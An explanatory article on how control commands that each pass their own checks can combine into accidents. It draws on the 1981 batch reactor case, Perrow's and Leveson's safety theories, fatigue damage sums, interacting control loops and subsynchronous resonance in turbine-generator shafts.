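# How individually correct control commands can combine into an accident

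## How an accident can follow from correct commands

Automated control systems run chemical plants, power grids and computer networks by issuing commands, such as to open a valve, raise a temperature or move load from one machine to another. Engineers usually test each command separately against the limits of the equipment it affects. In some accidents, every command passed its test, but their combined effect caused harm. Safety researchers have written about such accidents since about 1980 and still disagree about how far better design can prevent them.

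One of the most cited cases involved a batch reactor, a vessel that a plant fills, takes through a reaction and empties again. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the vessel and the flow of cooling water into a reflux condenser. The catalyst drove a reaction that gave off heat, and the condenser removed the heat by turning rising vapour back into liquid. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, described the accident in a company newsletter of October 1981, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers has put online as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. The accident happened at another company's plant, which later writers place in England.

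The program's general rule for faults was to sound an alarm and leave every controlled setting unchanged. Catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the program had just begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low starting flow. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false. By then the reactor had overheated, and the relief valve had lifted and discharged the reactor's contents into the air.

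### The terms, applied to the reactor

A command is an instruction that changes a plant or system. A controller issues commands and can be a person, a program, a protective relay or an AI agent. The reactor's controller issued three commands that mattered: add catalyst, raise the water, and hold everything. The hold counts as a command because it cancelled an increase already under way. Each command was locally correct, meaning that it passed every check the controller applied, given the information the controller had.

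Every controller also relies on a process model, a set of assumptions about the current condition and behaviour of the thing it controls. The model may be in an operator's head or built into code by a programmer. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) lists such a model among four requirements for control, alongside a goal, a means of acting on the system and a means of finding out its state. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many. The reactor's fault rule rested on a very small model, in which a plant that is fine now stays fine if nothing moves. That is often true of a plant in steady running, but not of a batch that has just received its catalyst. In batch processes generally, the right emergency shutdown depends on the state the process is in (Margetts, 1987).

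The heat that the fresh catalyst was about to release was a hidden state, a condition that affects what a command will do but that the controller either does not measure or does not use when it chooses the command. In the reactor, the information was available because the program controlled the catalyst flow, but the fault rule did not use it. In other cases the instrument measures the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from Kletz's casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant that relied on its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another source. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line kept its pressure, so the alarm did not sound.

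Leveson writes that the reactor accident involved no component failures, but in Kletz's account the low-oil signal was false, so something in the sensor or its wiring must have malfunctioned. Even so, a real oil leak at the same moment would have triggered the same hold, and the reactor would have overheated in the same way. A better oil sensor would have prevented this accident, but not a similar one triggered by a genuine fault.

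The design lacked a rule about how the commands relate to each other. Leveson's rule is that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Chen and Motet (2009) wrote a similar rule in mathematical form in *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata*. They modelled the program as a machine that steps between states, with a letter for each action: c for opening the catalyst, w for opening the water, l for receiving the low-oil signal, a for the alarm, and e for ending operations. Normal running produces the sequence cwcwcw and so on. The original design also allowed cwclae, where the signal arrives after the catalyst valve opens and before the water valve does. Chen and Motet then added a second machine that accepts only sequences in which w follows every c, and combined the two. The combined machine cannot produce cwclae, but it can still respond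 to the signal once the water valve is open.

Both rules treat the water as either on or off. In Kletz's account the water was already flowing, but too slowly, so a program could follow either rule and still overheat the reactor. A sufficient rule has to specify an amount, such as "enough flow to remove the heat that this much catalyst will produce", and whoever writes it has to know the chemistry.

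### The layers of a modern plant

The 1981 reactor had one program and a few operators, but a large plant today has several layers of control, each with its own process model.

The lowest level of control consists of regulatory loops. Each loop measures one quantity, such as a temperature or a flow, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or a motor's speed to reduce the difference. Many plants also have higher-level controllers that keep several quantities within limits at once. Washington University in St. Louis' *ChE 477 Lecture Notes* distinguish hard limits from soft ones. The maximum flow of cooling water is a hard limit because the flow cannot increase once the valve is fully open. The maximum pressure allowed in a tank may be a soft limit, which a controller may occasionally exceed by a small amount.

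The optimiser, a program that sits higher still, chooses setpoints to improve output, cost or efficiency within stated limits, and the loops below carry out its choices. It affects safety partly through the operating point it tends to choose. According to *Chapter 0. Introduction to Course*, a text on plant-wide control, the most economical steady state usually lies at several limits at once, such as a reactor's maximum cooling. A plant running there is within every limit but has very little cooling left if something else happens.

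Operators supervise all this, respond to alarms, and approve or refuse recommendations, which are commands that need a person's consent. Their view of the process has narrowed over the past century. ARIA (2015), the French database of industrial accidents, shows a 1917 reactor that workers had to load and monitor from close by. People standing beside a machine could feel its heat and hear it shake, but operators in a control room have only what the designers decided to display. Leveson points out that designers who failed to foresee a situation probably also failed to foresee what operators would need to see in it. She adds that a program that only advises is still part of the control loop, because its errors affect the plant when a person follows its advice.

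The protective system comes last. It is equipment, separate from normal control, that shuts a process down when some quantity crosses a fixed limit. According to IChemE's newsletter, many companies in 1981 refused to use computers for protective systems because a software fault can go unnoticed until a rare set of conditions triggers it. This separation protects well against a broken controller, but less well against a combination of commands whose effect appears too late or in a quantity with no set limit. The reactor's relief valve, a simple protective device, worked properly and in doing so released the chemicals into the air.

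Usually, no single designer sees all the layers together. The controllers and operator screens in one plant often come from different vendors or engineering teams, as AIChE's *Industrial Process Control Systems* notes, and can differ in control strategy and alarm handling. Commands also take time to act. A valve responds after a delay, the process responds later still, and the sensor may report only at intervals, so a controller can issue its next command before the effect of another controller's last one has appeared.

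### Perrow and Leveson on whether such accidents are inevitable

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, to the subject, and he set out his theory in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory is based on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way that no designer expected and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from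 the structure of the system, and he concluded that society should give up some systems with catastrophic potential, including existing nuclear power plants.

*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident narrowly, as one in which two or more failures interact even though everyone tries hard to be safe. Chernobyl and Fukushima did not qualify. Perrow attributed both disasters to management failures that complexity and coupling had merely aided. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

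Perrow's accidents start from failures, but Leveson's can also happen when every component works. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* distinguishes accidents caused by broken components from those caused by interactions between working ones. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software did what its requirements specified but mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. An accident therefore means that the design or the organisation failed to enforce some constraint on how the parts interact, such as the rule that water must be added before catalyst. Her theory, called STAMP, also underlies a method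 of hazard analysis, which is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs.

If accidents come from missing constraints, engineers can look for those constraints and add them. For this reason, Dulac and colleagues call Perrow "overly pessimistic". They agree with him that redundancy, or adding backup parts, increases complexity, encourages people to take risks, and sometimes causes the accident itself. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they say redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the links between parts, or fit interlocks that physically prevent an unsafe sequence, and several of these make the system simpler.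 Some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, don't require anyone to foresee what will cause an accident.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), an earlier journal version, also disputes Perrow's evidence. He had placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He had rated manufacturing as low-risk, but it includes refineries and chemical plants with high accident rates. Perrow had conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some of the ratings from accident rates, which would make his argument circular.

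The criticism of Perrow's classification seems sound, but the claim about redundancy is too strong, at least as a description of his later position. In his 2012 essay he presents modularity, a design of separate units whose failures stay inside them, as the safer alternative to tight integration, and says he had already drawn attention to it in his 1984 book. This is very close to the loosening of links that his critics recommend. The remaining disagreement is over how much engineers can find in advance. The reactor accident offers some support for both views. The missing rule can be stated in one sentence, which favours Leveson's view, but the company's hazard study did not find it because those involved treated the computer as a black box. Checking every combination of commands also quickly becomes impractical. A plant with 100 possible commands has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three,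 even before considering the order, the timing or the state of the plant.

The number of combinations that matter has probably grown. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) argue that chemical plants became cheaper to run by recycling material, reusing heat between units and often changing their optimal operating point. Each of these practices connects parts that designers could once treat separately.

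### Three ways in which commands combine

Commands can combine through accumulated damage. Suppose that each start of a machine uses up 1/200 of a bolt's fatigue life, and that a check rejects any start that would use more than 1/100. Because the check keeps no record of earlier starts, it passes every one, including the 200th, when the bolt reaches the end of its expected life. The commands may be years apart, and their order may hardly matter.

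Correct commands can also combine into an accident by drawing on a shared margin. Suppose two units of a plant take cooling water from the same main, which has 100 cubic metres an hour to spare. Each unit needs 60 more, and each controller confirms that 60 is available if nothing else changes. Both controllers are right, but the two commands together need 20 more than the main can spare. The shortage comes from the overlap between the commands, regardless of what happened earlier. Testing the commands together would catch the problem, provided that somebody has recognised that the margin is shared. The same kind of problem can develop more slowly in organisations. Leveson recounts that before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers had made separate decisions to shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, until almost any small error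 could start a disaster.

The remaining way is for information to go out of date between a check and the action that relies on it. A worker confirms that a valve is shut and walks off to start a pump, but a colleague opens the valve for a good reason before he gets there. The delay causes the accident, so a larger margin or a better record of wear would not help. The reactor fits this category best, because the program held the water at a flow that had suited the vessel before the catalyst was added.

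Real accidents mix these. Wear reduces a margin, for instance, and an old reading conceals the reduction.

### Correct by whose standard

Under the definition of locally correct, even a controller that checks nothing is never wrong. The term describes what happened at the moment of the command and does not excuse anyone. Whether the command was correct in a fuller sense depends on what the issuer should have known, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about that.

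Leveson and Perrow differ sharply on Bhopal. Leveson looks at what each decision-maker could see. She holds that most decisions like those made there are sound by local standards, given the budgets and deadlines people work under, and that it is hard or impossible for one person to judge their safety when it depends on what other departments decide. Perrow looks at what the company had a duty to find out, and counts Bhopal among the accidents that were waiting to happen because of management failures.

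The answer can also change when a new fact turns up. In 1994 American forces shot down an American helicopter over northern Iraq. The official report, as Leveson describes it, lists among the preceding events that the helicopter's pilots did not switch to the radio frequency required in the zone. A separate account found that the commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from that rule to reduce a different danger. The official report treated the pilots' choice of frequency as an error, but according to the second account they were following orders.

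When software is involved in an accident, the search for a cause usually moves from the program to the people who specified it. Kletz's chapter on control opens with a finding by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that inadequate specification was the main cause of control system failure. He likewise blamed the reactor accident on the design team, since the program had followed its instructions. The team had given one blanket instruction for all faults without asking what it would do at each stage of a batch. They could have found out by reading the fault rule alongside the sequence for adding catalyst.

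## Two calculations: wear that multiplies and control loops that upset each other

Engineers can find some harmful combinations only by calculation, however carefully they read the rules. In one of the two calculations below, two programs together wear out a metal part that would survive either one alone. In the other, two controllers push a process away from its setpoints, although each would bring it back if the other's output stayed fixed.

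### Metal fatigue and the damage sum

Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under a load that rises and falls many times, even though no single load is large enough to break the part. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, began publishing tests on axles in 1860. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) recounts his conclusions that the size of the stress swing mattered most and that a steady pull on top of it made fatigue worse. Engineers now express the swing as the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, in megapascals (MPa).

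To find out how long a part will last, testers load similar specimens at different stress ranges and count the cycles until each one breaks. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the middle of the resulting curve is close to a straight line, which means that

N = C / Sᵐ

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress range, and C and m are constants. Slange, Deul and colleagues (2026), in *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit ...*, fitted the curve to about 3,000 tests of welded steel joints and found an m of 3.08, close to the value of 3 that designers typically use. With m at 3, doubling the stress range cuts the life to an eighth. At low stresses the curve flattens, and many design codes assume a fatigue limit below which a steady cycle does no damage.

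Real loads vary, so a designer needs a way to combine cycles of different sizes. Palmgren proposed one for ball bearings in 1924, and Miner, in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, derived and tested the same rule in 1945. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress range, then n₁ such cycles use up the fraction n₁/N₁ of its life. The damage sum adds the fractions for all the stress ranges:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

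The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. In Miner's own tests on aluminium sheet, specimens broke at values of D between 0.61 and 1.45, averaging very close to 1, according to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019).

A sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms, but fatigue does not. In 1959 a German researcher, Kowalewski, applied the same set of stress cycles in regular blocks and in random order, and the random order gave shorter lives. A single heavy load early on can also lengthen a part's life. Before the fatigue test of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, the makers had pressurised the test fuselage to twice its maximum service pressure. Schütz explains that this left the metal at the window corners in compression, which protected it from cracking. The aircraft in service had no such protection, and two of them broke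 up in 1954. (Schütz adds that a later analysis put the main blame on the design of the fuselage frames.)

Miner's rule also doesn't account for whether the stress cycles occur at high or low tension. Zhang and Maddox (2009), in *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra*, applied the same set of stress ranges to welded steel plates in three ways. One plate broke at a damage sum of 0.41 when every cycle dipped from the same high tension, while a similar plate lasted until 4.08 when every cycle rose from the same low tension. The second plate lasted about ten times as long as the first, although Miner's rule predicts the same life for both.

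Even parts with identical histories break at different times. In the fit by Slange and colleagues, about two thirds of the joints under constant loading had lives between 0.6 and 1.7 times the typical one. A damage sum of 1 therefore has a statistical meaning. *Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (2024) explains that if the curve marks the life by which a given share of specimens has failed, the same share of parts will have failed under the varying load when the sum reaches 1. If the curve is drawn through the middle of the data, that share is half.

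### Two optimisers and one part

In an invented example, a plant fills and empties a pressure vessel 40 times a day, and each filling puts one stress cycle of 100 MPa through a welded bracket. The bracket survives 1,000,000 cycles at that stress, and its life falls with the cube of the stress. Over 20 years it goes through 40 × 365 × 20 = 292,000 cycles, so its damage sum is 0.292.

One optimiser schedules the fillings. It proposes 80 smaller batches a day to save energy. This doubles the damage sum to 0.584, which is below 1, so the command passes. Another optimiser sets the pressure and proposes an increase that raises the stress range by 26 per cent. Since 1.26³ is almost exactly 2, the bracket's life halves to about 500,000 cycles. At the original 40 cycles a day, the damage sum is again 0.584, so this command also passes.

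With both changes, the bracket goes through 584,000 cycles in 20 years but can survive only about 500,000. The damage sum is 1.168, so the bracket is expected to fail after about 17 years.

A joint check that adds the effects would miss this. Each change on its own raises the sum by 0.292, so the check would add both increases to the starting value of 0.292 and get 0.876. But the extra cycles are also stronger, so the two doublings multiply the starting value by four, to 1.168, which takes the bracket's sum past 1.

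A similar error occurs in offshore engineering, where designers of cables and risers (the pipes between the seabed and a platform) often calculate the fatigue from each source of loading separately and add up the results. DNV's *SIMFAT*, a project proposal from the Norwegian classification society, would keep the simple sum but correct it for the higher stress that arises when the loads act at the same time. The correction can be large. Suppose two loads each produce a stress range of 50 MPa in the bracket, and their peaks coincide. Each load alone would allow 8,000,000 cycles, so adding the damage gives a life of 4,000,000 cycles. But the combined range is 100 MPa, which reduces the bracket's life to 1,000,000 cycles.

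The optimisers' example doesn't require a fault in either program. Each one used the right formula, but with the other's setting from before the change. If the pressure optimiser had read the new filling rate from the schedule, its check would have returned 1.168 and it would have rejected the increase.

### The same check with a wrong constant

Now suppose the plant runs a joint check that correctly multiplies the effects, but its database gives the bracket's life at 100 MPa as 2,000,000 cycles. Every damage sum then comes out at half its true value.

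| Commands in force | True damage sum after 20 years | Sum with the wrong constant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Twice as many cycles | 0.584 | 0.292 |
| 26 per cent more stress | 0.584 | 0.292 |
| Both changes | 1.168 | 0.584 |

The joint check now passes the combination that breaks the bracket. The mistake is also hard to discover from experience, because while only one of the changes is in force, the true sum stays below 1 and the bracket lasts its 20 years, as the database predicts. The accident happens only if both changes are in force and the number is wrong, since with the right number the check would have stopped the pair.

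Such a constant can be wrong because of a data error, a replacement part in a different alloy, ageing in service, or deliberate tampering. The error can be larger than the factor of two assumed here. The British standard BS 7608 sorts welded joints into classes, each with its own curve. The design constant for class F, which covers strips welded to the face of a plate, is 2.5 times the one for class G, which covers similar strips welded to its edge. Choosing the wrong class would therefore distort the check more than the assumed error does. So would using the average class G curve instead of the design curve, since the average curve gives lives about 2.3 times as long.

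Switching to a stronger steel does not raise the fatigue strength of a welded joint. TWI's *Fatigue design rules for welded structures* (2000) explains that cracks grow through strong and ordinary steel at much the same rate. Surroundings also affect fatigue life. According to a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some stainless steels can have a fatigue life 15 times shorter in reactor cooling water than in air. Standards change too. OMAE's *Fatigue and Fracture Reliability 2* describes a DNV revision that altered the curves for some ground welds, so a database that was right when somebody filled it may not match the current edition. A curve can also be wrong in the first place, like the damage curve that engineers had used to judge a heat exchanger safe at the Anacortes refinery in 2010.

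### Two controllers that are stable only alone

The bracket failed after years of wear. Two controllers can cause problems within minutes, without any wear, if each one's corrections disturb the other.

Take a process with two inputs, u₁ and u₂, and two outputs:

y₁ = u₁ + 2u₂
y₂ = 2u₁ + u₂

All four quantities are departures from normal running, so both setpoints are zero. Two pumps feeding two tanks would behave roughly like this if each pump sent a third of its flow to its own tank and the rest to the other. Controller 1 measures y₁ and adjusts u₁, and controller 2 does the same with y₂ and u₂. Both are integral controllers, which keep changing their command while an error remains, at a rate equal to the error times a constant k, called the gain.

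With u₂ fixed, controller 1 works well. If y₁ is too high, the controller lowers u₁, y₁ falls by the same amount, and the error decays. Controller 2 works equally well when u₁ is fixed, so an engineer who tested the loops one at a time would approve both.

Now suppose both controllers run, with y₁ starting one unit too high and y₂ one unit too low. For simplicity, each controller corrects its whole error in one step. Controller 1 lowers u₁ by 1 and controller 2 raises u₂ by 1. The new y₁ is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and the new y₂ is −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. Both errors have doubled, and after another step they are 4 and −4. Each controller has moved its input in the right direction by the right amount, given what it assumes about the process, but the other controller's move affects its output twice as strongly as its own move does.

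When the controllers act continuously, the equations are

dy₁/dt = −k(y₁ + 2y₂)
dy₂/dt = −k(2y₁ + y₂)

Adding the two equations shows that the sum y₁ + y₂ changes at a rate of −3k times its value, so it decays quickly. Subtracting them shows that the difference y₁ − y₂ changes at a rate of +k times its value, so it grows without limit. These two patterns of motion are the system's modes, and one growing mode is enough to make the system unstable. An error that pushed both outputs up equally would disappear, so an operator who happened to test with such a disturbance would see nothing wrong.

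A lower gain only slows the growth. With k at 0.1 per minute the difference doubles about every seven minutes, and with k at 0.01 doubling takes over an hour. Giving the controllers different gains does not help either. *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods* (2019) describes the Niederlinski index, a test that shows this without simulation. For two loops, the index is the determinant of the process gain matrix divided by the product of the two process gains that the controllers act through, here (1 × 1 − 2 × 2)/(1 × 1) = −3. If the index is negative and each loop is stable alone, no choice of integral gains can make them stable together.

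### Bristol's relative gain array

*On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control* (Bristol, 1966), a two-page paper from the instrument maker Foxboro, gave control engineers a simple warning sign for this problem. Bristol measured the effect of an input on an output twice, once with all the other controllers switched off and once with all of them holding their own outputs perfectly constant. The ratio of the first measurement to the second is the relative gain, and the table of these ratios for every input and output is the relative gain array.

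In the example, raising u₁ by 1 with u₂ fixed raises y₁ by 1. But if controller 2 is holding y₂ at zero, it must lower u₂ by 2, so y₁ becomes 1 − 4 = −3. The relative gain is 1/(−3) = −1/3.

The minus sign means that controller 2's response reverses the effect of u₁ on y₁. Controller 1 lowers u₁ to lower y₁, but y₁ rises once controller 2 has responded. A ratio of 1 would mean that the other loop makes no difference, and Bristol recommended connecting each output to an input whose relative gain is positive and as near to 1 as possible. Each row of the array adds up to 1, so the relative gain between u₂ and y₁ is 4/3. This suggests swapping the connections, so that u₂ controls y₁ and u₁ controls y₂. With the same process and controllers, the modes are then −3k and −k, and every error dies away.

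Bristol's measure began as a rule of thumb. Grosdidier (1986) noted that it had become widely accepted anyway, and linked it rigorously to stability. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) state the resulting theorem in *Multivariable Feedback Control*. If a stable process has integral controllers and one of the connections has a negative relative gain, at least one of the following is true: the whole system is unstable, the loop with that connection is unstable by itself, or the system becomes unstable when somebody switches that loop off.

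Because of the last possibility, a plant can run smoothly even when the value is negative. In the example, an engineer could reverse the direction of controller 2 and give it a lower gain than controller 1. The pair would then be stable, but controller 2 would be unstable without controller 1. Switching controller 1 to manual for maintenance, normally a harmless command, would trigger that instability. The same thing would happen if controller 1's valve reached the end of its travel, because a controller that cannot move its valve is effectively disconnected.

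A process can also become unstable while it is running. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse a pair of loops in which u₁ affects y₂ five times as strongly as it affects y₁. The two loops together are stable as long as the effect of u₂ on y₁ stays below 0.2. When that effect is 0.17, the relative gain is positive but large, at 6.7, and the effect needs to rise by only 18 per cent to reach the limit. A wrong figure in the engineer's model could hide the danger, much as the wrong constant did for the bracket. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter by Åström and Hägglund (2006), describes a process that changes more gradually. As an engineer raises the gain of one loop from zero to 0.8, the other loop's response to its own input falls to about a ninth of its original strength, even though nobody has adjusted that loop. Beyond a gain of 1, the response changes sign.

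One-way interaction cannot destabilize two loops that are each stable alone. If u₁ disturbs y₂ but u₂ has no effect on y₁, the disturbance never returns to the controller that caused it, so the two loops remain stable together.

### What the calculations leave out

The bracket's check treated any damage sum below 1 as safe, but according to Slange and colleagues, design codes and guidelines often set the maximum at 0.5 or 0.2. At a limit of 0.5, each optimiser's command would have failed the check on its own, with a sum of 0.584, and at 0.2 even the original 40 cycles a day would have failed.

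The codes do this because fatigue lives vary. If the bracket typically lasts 1,000,000 cycles, and lives vary as much as those of the joints that Slange and colleagues studied, fewer than 1 in 100 brackets would break within 20 years under the original commands. About 1 in 7 would break with either change alone, and about 6 in 10 with both. By that standard, neither optimiser's command was safe even alone, although each stayed below the limit chosen for the check.

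A stricter limit makes the accident less likely, but changes that pass separately can still exceed the limit together. Suppose a part starts with a damage sum of 0.15 and three optimisers each propose a change that would double it. Each calculates a sum of 0.30, which passes a limit of 0.5, but together the changes produce 1.20. The safety margin also has to cover other effects. The American code for pressure vessels allows a sum of 1 but sets its design curves below the test results by a factor of 2 on strain or 20 on cycles, whichever is safer. That margin was meant to cover scatter, surface finish and the size of real components. Reactor water that shortens a life by a factor of 15 would use up most of the factor of 20. In Zhang and Maddox's tests of two types of joint, plates with the weaker type that dipped from a high tension broke at sums of about 0.6, even when the sums were calculated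 from the standard's design curve, which already includes a safety margin.

The example had only large cycles, but a plant's computer may also make many small adjustments. A check that ignores stress cycles below the fatigue limit would treat these as harmless. In Zhang and Maddox's tests on the weaker type of joint, cycles at 27 per cent of the supposed limit still did their full share of damage when mixed with larger ones. A damage sum also doesn't cover every way metal breaks. Cold steel can crack suddenly without repeated loading, as it did at Longford in 1998 after operators restarted the flow of hot oil into a chilled heat exchanger.

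The calculation for the two loops left out the limits of the equipment. Real valves stop when they are fully open or shut, so the errors would not grow forever. In the symmetrical example, u₁ would end at its lower limit and u₂ at its upper limit, with y₁ too high and y₂ too low. Each controller would still be pushing its valve in the direction it was programmed to treat as correct, but neither valve could move any further. An alarm or a protective system might act well before then.

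It also assumed that the process responds instantly. Åström and Hägglund warn that the relative gain array describes only slow changes. Skogestad and Postlethwaite disagree, and recommend calculating the array for the speed at which the controllers work. In their example, a pressurised vessel that separates oil and gas, the array for very slow changes clearly indicates one way of connecting the valves, but the opposite way works better when the process has a delay of five seconds or more. The choice also depends on how detailed the model is. In *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026), a study of a cement plant, the recommended connections changed when the model treated the cooling air as three separate flows instead of one.

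A good result from the array does not prove that a set of loops is safe. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a process with four inputs and four outputs in which every chosen connection has the ideal relative gain of 1. Each loop is stable alone, but all four together can be unstable. For processes with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, *Feasible Pairings for Decentralized Integral Controllability of Non-Square Systems* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee the loops can be adjusted independently, but leaves open which conditions are necessary.

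## Turbine shafts since 1970: counting the fatigue that each switching operation uses up

The two problems in those calculations, a metal part that wears out and a feedback loop that amplifies its own errors, occurred together in a generator shaft at the Mohave power station in southern Nevada. The steam turbines and generator of each unit at such a station sit on one long steel shaft. The shaft of one Mohave unit failed in 1970 and again in 1971, and each repair took several months. The second failure happened before anyone had found the cause of the first, according to *Torsional Interaction Between Electrical Network Phenomena and Turbine-Generator Shafts* (2006), a study by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute.

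The switching commands behind the failures were ordinary and, by the standards of 1970, correct. The inductive reactance of a long power line limits how much power it can carry. From about 1950, utilities cancelled part of this reactance by putting capacitors in series with the line. Farmer and Agrawal write in *Subsynchronous resonance* that by 1971 capacitors cancelled up to 70 per cent of the reactance of some long lines, and that utilities had worried little about side effects. Both failures followed switching that left the Mohave unit feeding only a line of this kind. The decision to run the unit again after the first failure is harder to judge than the switching, because nobody yet knew what had broken the shaft.

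### Subsynchronous resonance

A series capacitor and the inductance around it form a circuit with a natural frequency of its own:

fₙ = f₀ √(X_C / X_L)

Here f₀ is the grid frequency (60 Hz in the United States), X_C is the capacitor's reactance, and X_L is the total inductive reactance of the line, transformer, generator and the rest of the network. The capacitor cancels only part of X_L, so fₙ is always below f₀, which is why it is called "subsynchronous".

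The shaft has natural frequencies too. It behaves like a row of heavy discs joined by springs, and the discs can twist against each other in several patterns. EPRI lists five frequencies for the original shaft at the Navajo station in Arizona: 15.7, 20.2, 25.6, 32.3 and 47.5 Hz. The resonance between shaft and circuit develops as follows:

1. A small disturbance on the grid starts the shaft twisting at one of its natural frequencies, fₘ.
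2. The generator's rotor now speeds up and slows down slightly fₘ times a second, so the generator produces extra currents at 60 − fₘ and 60 + fₘ.
3. If 60 − fₘ equals the natural frequency of the circuit, the circuit hardly opposes that current, which becomes large.
4. The magnetic field of this current pulls on the rotor with a torque that alternates at 60 − (60 − fₘ) = fₘ, the frequency at which the shaft is already twisting.
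5. If the torque adds more energy in each cycle than friction removes, the twist grows.

For the 20.2 Hz pattern, the matching current has a frequency of 39.8 Hz. The circuit resonates at that frequency when X_C/X_L is (39.8/60)², or 0.44. The other four patterns give ratios between 0.04 and 0.55, so an engineer who sizes a capacitor only for the needs of the line could match any of the five by accident.

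Friction removes very little energy from a twisting shaft. Huster, Eckert and Pohle, in *Calculation and measurement of torsionals in large steam turbosets*, put the damping ratio at about 0.1 per cent or lower. At 0.1 per cent, a twisting oscillation loses about 0.6 per cent of its amplitude in each cycle, so one at 20 Hz takes five and a half seconds to halve.

EPRI simulated the situation that Mohave had been in. After a fault on one of the lines leaving a power station, the protection correctly disconnected that line, leaving the generator connected only through a line with a series capacitor. The twist in the generator's shaft then grew exponentially. At another station in the simulated network, one with many lines, nearby capacitors made no significant difference. Whether a capacitor was safe therefore depended on which other lines were in service, which can change in a twentieth of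 a second.

Walker, Bowler and colleagues (1975) tested the second unit at Mohave and measured its natural frequencies and its damping at various loads. Engineers can use such measurements to predict the resonance and design around it, but only if someone does the study. *Forensic analysis of gas turbine generator shaft failures*, from the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy, describes a gas-fired station that began commercial operation in 2016 close to several lines with series capacitors. Nobody had analysed the risk of resonance, partly because engineers expected gas turbines to be less vulnerable than steam turbines. Power oscillated at the natural frequencies of the shafts, and operators had to shut units down by hand several times.

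A controller can cause the same growth in twisting without any capacitor. In 1969, at the Lambton station in Ontario, a device meant to steady the generator's power took its speed signal from a point on the shaft where the twisting was strong, so its corrections reinforced the twisting. Engineers fixed such problems by filtering the shaft's natural frequencies out of the signal.

### When a second shock arrives

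Ordinary switching also twists shafts. Suppose a sudden change in load leaves a shaft oscillating with a twist of A cos ωt, where ω is 2π times the frequency. An equal shock after a time T adds A cos ω(t − T). As long as the steel is elastic, the two motions simply add up, and the combined amplitude is

2A |cos(ωT/2)|

If T is a whole number of oscillation periods, the second shock doubles the twist to 2A. If the second shock arrives a quarter of a period earlier or later, the twist is 1.41A, and at half a period earlier or later the shock cancels the twist almost completely.

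Fatigue magnifies these differences. With an exponent of 5 in the fatigue curve, compared with 3 for the bracket, doubling the twist does 2⁵ = 32 times as much damage per cycle. If one isolated shock does one unit of damage, two shocks far apart do two units in total, but two shocks in phase do about 32. A check that tests the second shock alone would then count one unit for a command that adds about 31. Even if the second shock is equally likely to arrive at any point in the oscillation, the expected total is about 11 units rather than two.

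In a real fault, the shocks often push in opposite directions. A short circuit near the station suddenly cuts the power the generator can deliver, and opening the circuit breakers restores it. Opposite shocks reinforce each other when they are an odd number of half periods apart. EPRI simulated a large nuclear unit whose shaft twisted mainly at 8.15 and 23.7 Hz. The worst moment to disconnect the faulty line was 3.5 to 4 grid cycles after the fault, which is about one half period of the slower twist and three of the faster one. The worst delay before reconnecting it was 11 cycles, or three half periods of the slower twist.

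Engineers cannot simply pick a harmless moment to switch, because breaker timing typically varies by up to half a grid cycle, which is a fifth of a period at 23.7 Hz.

### Reconnecting a line after a fault

Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning starts an arc, the breakers at both ends open, the arc goes out, and the line is usable again. Many utilities therefore use high-speed reclosing, which reconnects the line automatically after 20 to 30 grid cycles (a third to half a second), before another line can fail and leave the network short of transmission capacity. The relay that triggers reclosing checks the line but not the generator shaft, which is still oscillating from the fault.

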